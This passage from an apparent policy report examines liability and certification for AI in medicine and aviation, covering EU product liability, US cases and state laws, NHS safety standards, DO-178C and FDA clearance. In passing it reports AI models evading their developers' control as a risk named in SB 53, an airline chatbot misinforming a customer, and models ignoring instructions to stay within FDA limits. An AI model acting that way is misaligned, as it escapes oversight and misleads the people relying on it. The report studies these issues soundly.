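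The patient could claim against the supplier of the discharge tool, but would have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused an injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court has to consider its reasonably foreseeable use. A third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the supplier could not avoid liability by blaming the nurse. It also could not rely on a contract that limited the patient's claim.

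The developer could be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies can settle afterwards how to split it. The patient then doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it.

A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the product maker's instructions. This is easy to apply if the tool sent the model an outdated medication list, because the tool's design was at fault. If the model doubled a dose that was correct in the record, the model appears to be at fault. But the developer could reply that a model that occasionally miscopies numbers is fine for drafting emails, and that the defect lay in the decision to use it for prescriptions. The directive does not explain how to judge a component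 that was not made for a particular use.

A hospital that only uses the tool is not its manufacturer, so a patient's claim against the hospital depends on national law, such as the law of negligence. The hospital could become a manufacturer if its own programmers built the tool, or if it substantially modified a bought one and put it back into service.

The directive also reduces the developer's advantage from knowing more about the model. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the defendant refuses. A court must also presume a defect or causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. Defendants may rebut these presumptions. These rules help an injured patient, but a hospital deciding whether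 to buy the tool cannot use them to obtain the same evidence in advance.

Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect arose after they put the product on the market. This defence does not cover software and updates within their control, so a supplier can still be liable for a fault introduced by a later model. Another defence protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Developers may try to use it because much about how language models work internally is unknown. It should not help with a dosing error that a few thousand test drafts would have revealed. Countries can also drop this defence. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in August 2026 that Finland's draft law did not include it, while Germany and several others planned to keep it. By then only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted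 their national laws.

Whether a faulty discharge sheet makes the software defective is less certain. The directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A supplier could argue that a wrong dose on a sheet is the same kind of bad information. The patient has a good counterargument, since the software's whole function was to produce a correct sheet, but no court has yet settled the point under the new directive.

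### Lost money falls outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a bank customer whose AI agent paid the wrong person would have to rely on a contract or other national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent.

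The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault, but abandoned it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an October 2026 interview with Ramsha Jahangir, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

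A small Canadian case shows how a customer can recover lost money from a deployer. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a policy. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another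 was not. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

Other courts do not have to follow this small-claims decision. Nobody in the case examined who had built the chatbot or why it went wrong. Holding the deployer responsible appeals to customers with modest claims mainly because, like Moffatt, they do not need to find this out.

A later American case tested whether liability could extend to the developer of an underlying model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot app, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and let the mother argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped to integrate its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January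 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling suggests that a developer closely involved in a product may face such a claim, though one that merely sold access to its model would have a stronger defence.

### American laws on developers address other dangers

Several US states now regulate the largest AI developers directly, but mainly to prevent catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The catastrophic risks it addresses include help with weapons of mass destruction and models that evade their developers' control. These risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a tool that doubled one patient's dose would fall far below the threshold.

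New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could, however, confirm that a developer had followed its safety framework without learning anything about how its model handles prescriptions.

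These laws sensibly address the dangers that McDermid and colleagues call upstream, which a hospital can do nothing about. But compliance with SB 53 is not evidence that a model is fit for medical work.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closer to ordinary liability. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). That might cover an AI agent that changed a prescription on its own, but it is less clear that it would cover an AI-written draft that a nurse had read and approved.

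General negligence law can apply to the developer, the product maker or the deployer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that US courts may use even voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to judge what a reasonable firm would have done. Following common industry practice does not always protect a firm from liability. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for failing to carry a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court might apply the same reasoning to a hospital that skipped a cheap test of a drafting tool, or to a developer that ignored repeated reports of wrong doses.

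### What developers pass on by contract

Developers also allocate responsibility through the terms they set for customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine, insurance and credit, without human review.

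Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classed healthcare, insurance and finance among its high-risk uses. If a customer's product gave consumers advice or decisions in these fields, the customer had to have a qualified professional review the output first and had to disclose that it was using AI. The policy made the customer responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the result.

Both policies therefore relied on a human reviewer whom somebody else had to provide. In the discharge example, the reviewer is a nurse. The developer's terms do not provide the hospital with more nurses or identify the errors they are most likely to miss. Checking 550 drafts a day, even at two minutes each, takes more than 18 hours of nursing time. A hospital that planned to save time with the tool may be tempted to allow less, and would then bear most of the blame.

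These terms could also cause difficulties for the developers. Under the EU rules, a developer must help a new provider unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer would struggle to show this when its terms permit medical and financial uses under certain conditions.

Terms can be stricter and more specific further down the chain. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes software from UpDoc that uses a language model to talk to patients with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it only to manage medication according to a plan that the patient's clinician has specified. McGuireWoods advises hospitals to decide exactly where such a tool must stop and a physician must take over, and to review their vendor contracts and malpractice insurance. This is sound advice, although a hospital can negotiate only with UpDoc, not with the developer of the underlying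 model.

### A working split in the English health service

The National Health Service in England has long divided safety work between the firms that make health software and the organisations that use it. NHS England's standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the deploying organisation. Both require a clinical risk management process, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. Each side must also appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training.

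For the discharge tool, the supplier might record the hazard that a stopped drug appears as current. It would describe the possible causes, estimate the risk and add a control, such as highlighting every difference between the old and new drug lists. It would pass its safety case and hazard log to the hospital, which would look for problems the supplier could not have known about. For example, one ward might still keep some prescriptions on paper, so they never reach the tool. The hospital might decide not to use the tool on that ward until the records were complete.

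The arrangement works well because the hospital can build on the manufacturer's safety work, and because a named clinician on each side has to examine the risk. A hospital that builds its own tool has to follow the manufacturer's standard as well as its own, even if it calls the tool an internal project.

But the two standards cover only two of the three roles. The supplier has to account for the model as part of its product, while neither standard requires the model's developer to keep a hazard log or appoint a safety officer. In the hazard log entry for "model copies the wrong dose", the supplier can describe a filter and report its own test results, but it usually cannot explain why the model makes the error or whether the next version will make it more often. A third safety file from the developer would help, even if it covered only known failure modes and changes between versions.

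### Should the deployer or the developer answer?

The best argument for holding the deployer responsible is that the deployer chooses how the tool is used. The hospital decides whether the tool drafts instructions for everyone or only for patients on one or two medicines, and how much time nurses have for checking. It can also decide not to use the tool at all. A developer with millions of customers cannot make those decisions for them. If the developer had to pay for every bad decision, it might ban all medical uses, including those where its model would make fewer errors than the staff. Bank supervisors similarly expect banks to answer for the models they buy.

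The hospital chooses how to use the model but cannot repair it. If it finds that the model often confuses two drugs, it can add a warning or stop using the tool, but the fault remains for everyone else. A small hospital may not see enough cases to notice the fault.

The opposite argument is that the developer should answer for safety because only it can inspect and repair the model, and one repair can protect every customer. Kierans and colleagues support this by comparing AI companies to nuclear operators, which can remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if they failed to take adequate security measures. They argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm further down the chain, even when others misuse their systems. The comparison is more persuasive for stolen or misused models than for hospital errors, because a nuclear operator controls its site but a developer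 doesn't control whether a hospital's medication list is up to date.

The developer is also less able to inspect and repair the model than this argument implies. Its engineers cannot trace a dosing error to a line of code, as an infusion pump's engineers could. They can retrain the model and test it again, but this may change other behaviour. Still, the developer can compare versions, look for the same error across many customers and withdraw a bad update. Nobody else can do these things nearly as well, except where the weights are public.

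Responsibility should therefore be divided among the three. The deployer should have to justify the use and show that its staff and records can support it. The developer should have to disclose known failures, warn customers before it changes the model, and fix faults that recur across different products. The product maker should have to show that the finished tool works for its stated purpose, since it chose the model and designed the tool around it. The patient should not have to work out which of them is responsible before getting compensation. For physical injuries, the new EU directive largely removes the need to decide between the product maker and the developer.

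The present arrangement is weakest at sharing information before anything goes wrong. Most of the EU's duties to share it do not apply until late 2027 or 2028, and American developer laws concern other risks. The FDA's proposed master file might let a developer give a regulator evidence that it would not show its customers. Elsewhere, the hospital has to get what information it can by contract. Before signing, it could ask the supplier for the model's known failure modes, access for testing on its own records, and notice of every model change. If the supplier cannot get these from the developer, the hospital has good reason to start with patients for whom a wrong draft would be easy to spot and unlikely to cause serious harm.

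## How aviation approves a system, and where machine learning fits

Before engineers design an aircraft system, they grade each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and that grade determines how much evidence they have to produce.

### From a failure to an assurance level

For a camera system that finds the runway during an approach and works out whether the aircraft is lined up with it, the engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function could fail, such as giving no guidance or giving wrong guidance without a warning, and describe the effect of each in every phase of flight. They don't ask what might cause the failures at this stage.

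They then put each failure into one of five classes. A failure in the lowest class has no effect on safety. A minor failure gives the crew slightly more work, and a major one significantly reduces the safety margin and may injure people. A hazardous failure may kill or seriously injure a few of those on board, and a catastrophic one normally means many deaths and the loss of the aircraft. If the camera system goes blank on a clear day, the pilots can look out of the window, so the failure is probably minor. If a system with the same camera and software steers the autopilot to one side of the runway in thick fog, the failure could be catastrophic.

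Regulators set a maximum probability for each class of failure. They based the strictest limit, for catastrophic failures, on accident history. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred different catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The choice of a hundred was arbitrary, but the limit has lasted for decades. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

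The class also sets the assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no safety effect. For software, the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators both accept:

| Worst failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Checked independently | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
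| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of each decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Engineers can lower the level of one part by adding another that works independently. If the aircraft would crash only when both the camera system and a radio landing aid gave wrong guidance, they could develop one at level A and the other at level C, or both at level B. They would first have to show that the two are independent. A shared power supply or a shared mistake in the requirements would undermine that claim.

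### What DO-178C requires, and why software has no failure rate

The largest jump in the table is from level D to level C. At level D, the developer mainly has to show that the software meets its top-level requirements. From level C upwards, the developer also has to account for the design and the code. Levels B and A together add only nine more objectives, but they require far more independent checking, which means checking by someone other than the author. That person may be a close colleague.

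The developer has to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that has none. They write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which DO-178C calls structural coverage. Code the tests don't reach may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program contains an unintended function.

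The coverage rules become stricter from level C to level A. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either low or slow. Level C requires only that the tests run every statement, so one test that sets off the warning is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, which takes at least four tests.

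None of this produces a failure rate for the software. Engineers can estimate how often a camera or a cable will break, because parts wear out in ways they can measure. A software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, but nobody knows how often that will be. Engineers therefore include the hardware but not the software when they calculate the probability that the camera system will fail. Testing alone could never demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, so meeting the 71 objectives for level A takes the place of a measured rate. The link between those objectives and the target rate rests on expert judgement. The good safety record of airliners supports that judgement, although nobody has measured how much of the record is due to DO-178C.

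### How the procedure failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight control software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The software met its requirements. The errors were in the hazard assessment, so structural coverage would not have revealed them.

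Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Indonesian investigators noted that, because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analysis that a higher class requires.

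Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, raising the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who decided what pilots would learn about the system. By then, the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of these employees said they perceived undue pressure.

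The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train for such a failure in a simulator. A law passed that December requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also bars the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

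The hospital that relies on nurses to catch wrong doses is making the same kind of assumption as Boeing, and it could test that assumption as Boeing should have, with realistic distractions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now warns about this in its guidance on AI, and wrote in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough (EASA, 2026).

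### What machine learning breaks

On the 737 MAX, engineers could at least trace the software's behaviour to a written requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that machine learning removes this traceability. As with the discharge tool, the developers of a neural-network camera system could write a requirement such as "locate the runway edges to within two metres", but could not trace it to particular weights.

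Structural coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. Almost every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test picture can produce 100% coverage. The network would then pass the level C rule without the engineers learning anything about unintended functions.

Systems at low assurance levels avoid most of these difficulties. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, agreed with the FAA on a method for approving a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. A bad suggestion would have a minor effect, so the network is at level D, which does not require structural coverage. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave Collins correct answers to compare it with. The project is a useful precedent for simple advisory functions, but it does not solve the problems that arise at higher assurance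 levels.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have made conventional processes work up to level C for selected uses, including a network that recognises runway signs. It concludes that standard verification is insufficient above that level. It also cites a literature review which found that no single method is enough across all levels.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

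EASA replaces the missing link between requirements and code with learning assurance. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data. Much of the scrutiny therefore moves from the code to the data.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a V for learning, which makes a W. For the camera system, the first V would begin with requirements for the neural network. The developers would collect and label pictures of runways, divide them into separate sets for training and testing, train the network, verify it on pictures not used in training, and then freeze it. In the second V, they would convert the frozen network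 to run on the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines used for training. They would then check that the network still behaved the same way and test it as part of the whole system.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives include documenting every step from the raw data to the final model. The developer must also set a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs, and test how it responds to small disturbances such as noise in an image. EASA expects the system to record data in service so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

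The developer must also declare the system's operational domain. For the camera system, this might be paved runways between 30 and 60 metres wide, in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, explains that EASA treats this declaration as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a requirement can still check whether the system was working within its declared limits.

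This assurance is weaker than the code tracing it replaces, which shows why the software behaved as it did. The operational domain records only the developer's claim to have prepared for the conditions, and the developer may leave out one that matters, such as low sun on a wet runway. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed a tabular format for these declarations in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), because developers had no further guidance on how to write them.

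EASA has applied its own method cautiously. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as initially accepting machine learning only in parts below levels B and A. A manufacturer can't get around this limit by placing the neural network inside a larger conventional system and claiming a lower level for the network.

### What regulators have published so far

Europe's rules for AI in aviation are still in draft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of proposed specifications that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the draft includes supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. EASA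 expects to add generative models later.

The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. In the meantime, a regulator can set special conditions for an individual project. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* does this because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

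EASA's concept papers are not binding, but they show where the rules may go next. EASA (2026) opened the proposed Issue 03 for comment from June until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes an EASA proposal to give manufacturers credit for making flying safer overall. A system with a demonstrable net benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The idea has merit, because strict rules can keep out a warning system that would prevent more accidents than it caused. But someone has to estimate the benefit before the system enters service, and Boeing's estimate of how pilots would respond to MCAS was badly wrong. EASA would have a dedicated board judge each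 claim of a net benefit.

The FAA has taken the opposite approach, starting with individual projects and leaving general standards for later. In its 2024 roadmap, it recommends using existing methods wherever they work and beginning with low-risk functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and limits the first approvals to learned AI. The FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since the designers must remain accountable for what it does.

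Both regulators are waiting for ED-324, also called ARP6983, a joint standard for machine learning from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first version will go no higher than level C and will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. It leaves out security and human factors.

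Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model. It would prefer more evidence about the finished model, including its expected error and how far its output shifts when an input changes slightly. The FAA has a good point, because a developer can follow a careful process and still train a poor model. Relying on such evidence would depart from DO-178C, under which developers do not estimate an error rate for software. Measured error rates are more informative for machine learning, but only if the test inputs resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

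### Where a large language model would stand

Few of these documents were written for general-purpose models. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, left large language models for a later issue. The first version of ED-324 will also exclude them, because developers train them mostly on unlabelled text and then with methods such as reinforcement learning.

Proposed Issue 03 brings off-the-shelf models into scope. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says that it cautiously allows them, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. The post does not say which assurance levels would be allowed. EASA initially excludes levels A and B even for neural networks whose developers control all the training data, so it would be surprising if a bought-in language model were allowed at those levels.

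An avionics firm that put a language model in a cockpit would struggle to meet the objectives for learning assurance. It would need to account for the training data, but only the model's developer knows what that was, and it probably included a large part of the public internet. The firm would also have difficulty declaring an operational domain. The camera system's limits are measurable physical quantities, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the range of what a pilot might type. The firm could restrict the pilot to a fixed menu of questions, but that would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

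The post also reports that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do almost any task, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified." EASA limits its scope to systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Engineers assign an assurance level from a hazard assessment, which they would not have for a system without a fixed function. A language model that answers questions about one aircraft's hydraulics does have a function they can assess.

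### AI tools used on the ground

General-purpose models can enter aviation more easily as tools that people use to design, maintain or certify aircraft. Working with EASA (2025), Lufthansa has studied a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. Such a tool may need qualification, which means separate evidence that people can rely on its output.

EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people use the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. DO-178C already applies a similar rule to software tools. A programmer could use a language model to write code for a level A system without qualifying the model, provided the team then met all 71 objectives for the code. If the team used the model to determine whether the code had passed its tests,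 and nobody checked the results, the model would need qualification.

The rule is sensible because it lets an airline benefit from a model that nobody can completely explain, but it depends on a strict reading of "fully". If the assistant suggests that a faulty valve caused a hydraulic warning, a mechanic can test the valve. If it lists four possible causes and omits a fifth, testing those four will not reveal the omission, so the mechanic must also work through the approved manual. A nurse who only reads a discharge sheet for obvious mistakes would fail this standard. Rebuilding the medicine list from the patient's record would come much closer to meeting it.

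### Aviation's answers to the six questions

1. **What does the regulator approve?** It approves the whole aircraft design, through a type certificate. Regulators also approve some equipment and the organisations that design aircraft, but approval of a device does not by itself permit anyone to install it. Software has no certificate of its own, and neither would a general-purpose model.

2. **Who sets the acceptable risk?** The regulator sets it as a probability for each class of failure. For software, the assurance level takes the place of the number.

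3. **What evidence does the sector require?** It requires a hazard assessment, traced requirements, reviews and tests, and the amount increases steeply with the possible harm. Machine learning adds evidence about the data and about performance on new inputs.

4. **Who checks it independently?** Colleagues of the author do much of the detailed checking. Company staff acting for the regulator, and the regulator's own engineers, then review the evidence. The 737 MAX showed how badly this can go when the regulator does not examine the most important assumptions itself.

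5. **How does the sector handle changes?** The manufacturer has to analyse what each change affects and obtain the necessary approval before the changed aircraft flies. A model supplier could not update an airborne model overnight, as it can with an office assistant. Even moving an unchanged neural network to a different computer calls for a new analysis.

6. **Where does a general-purpose model stand?** It has no settled route into safety-critical airborne functions. EASA's latest concept paper may open one for less critical uses, and airlines and manufacturers can already use such models on the ground if they independently verify the results.

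## How medical devices are cleared, and where generative AI fits

A firm that makes health software first has to determine whether its product is a medical device, which depends mainly on the purpose the firm offers it for. Autopilots don't raise a similar question, because everyone agrees that an autopilot is part of an aircraft.

### Intended use decides whether software is a device

US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose, so software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention from labels, advertising and other statements, so two firms could sell identical code and only one would be selling a medical device. The same rule applies to generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes firms through FDA review, quotes the agency in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical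 Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as writing that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's latest guidance on one of these exclusions, which covers software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

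The discharge tool is a borderline case. If it only put a doctor-approved medication list into plain language, the supplier could argue that it was a writing aid. If it worked out doses or decided which old drugs to stop, it would be recommending treatment. The exclusion might then depend on whether the nurse could see where each line came from, and on whether the FDA regarded the nurse or the patient as the user, since software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

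The FDA relaxed its interpretation of the medical device definition in January 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer several options to stay outside that definition. The agency now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define that phrase. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the new guidance no longer strictly rules out risk scores. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also stopped treating time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the condition about supporting a professional.

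Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions the law did not contain. The FDA's commissioner presented the revisions as a way to promote AI. But *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the revised guidance does not specifically mention AI and that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment.

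The hardest condition for a language model to meet is that a doctor can review the basis for its recommendation. A model can always produce convincing reasons, but they may not be what led it to the recommendation. A doctor can still check the recommendation against the patient's record and a guideline, which would serve the rule's purpose better than reading the model's explanation.

### How a general chatbot stays outside

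A chatbot's developer can avoid device regulation by not offering the chatbot for a medical purpose. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, for example, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although people can still ask it whether their chest pain is serious.

In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025), Gary Weissman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested how much such limits restrict a model's output. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's conditions for staying outside the device definition, told the models to comply, and then described patients. Both models complied when asked about preventive care. In emergencies such as cardiac arrest, stroke and opioid overdose, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama 3 about half the time. This advice named a specific diagnosis or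 treatment and was generally medically sound.

Both models are now obsolete. The FDA has also since changed its position on time-critical decisions, so some of those answers might no longer count as device-like if a doctor had asked. The change does not affect answers given to the public, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. In the experiment, telling a model to stay within the rules did not reliably make it do so, yet the developer's legal position depends on what the developer intended rather than on what the model produces.

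Companies that make medical products use the same boundary. In 2024, the glucose monitor firm Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the same publication that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space."

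### How risk determines the evidence

The FDA places software that counts as a device in one of three classes. Class I devices carry the least risk, and most reach the market without FDA review. Class II covers moderate risk, and class III covers the highest, including devices that sustain life. As in aviation, higher-risk classes require more evidence, but the FDA sets no general limit on failure rates, such as one failure in a billion hours.

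Manufacturers usually set their own risk limits using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. An analyst can estimate the likelihood by multiplying the chance that a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it then leads to harm.

Suppose, as before, that the discharge tool produces 200 dangerous drafts a year. If nurses catch 90% of them, 20 reach patients. If one in ten of those patients then suffers serious harm, the hospital group should expect two serious injuries a year. This estimate depends heavily on the 90% catch rate, which the manufacturer would have to measure. ISO 14971 does not specify whether two injuries a year is acceptable. The manufacturer has to set its criteria in advance, reduce the risk, and weigh the remaining risk against the benefit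 to patients.

The standard ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The manufacturer should first make the design safer, for example by having ordinary code copy each dose from the record so that the language model never writes a number. Protective measures come second, such as an automatic comparison of the draft with the record. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people noticing and remembering them.

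A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain software. It puts software in class A if a failure could not cause injury, class B if it could cause only minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Class C software needs the most detailed design and testing, but the standard does not require the structural coverage that aviation does.

IEC 62304 also has a category for software written for another purpose, called "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer must state what it needs the software to do, record the exact version, and review the supplier's list of known faults. A general-purpose model fits this description, but the rules work poorly for it. The supplier of the discharge tool could state what it needs from the model, but the model's developer is unlikely to have a list of faults as specific as "confuses these two drugs".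 Recording the version also helps little if the developer can change the model without changing its name.

### Three routes to the US market

Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

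A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route. The FDA judges the device on its own evidence and, if it grants the request, creates a new device type with its own requirements. Later products can use that device as their predicate, so the first generative AI product to be granted a De Novo request would influence the evidence its competitors have to supply.

Class III devices normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must supply enough scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

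The comparison with a predicate has drawn criticism for decades. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process was not designed to determine whether a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. DePuy, for example, obtained clearance for an artificial hip without a clinical trial, then recalled it in 2010. Researchers later traced the hip's chain of predicates through decades of earlier devices, some of which surgeons had stopped using.

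The criticism applies more strongly to machine learning, because two neural networks with the same intended use may make mistakes on quite different patients, whereas two infusion pumps with the same motor are likely to fail in similar ways. More than 96% of AI devices nonetheless go through 510(k), according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

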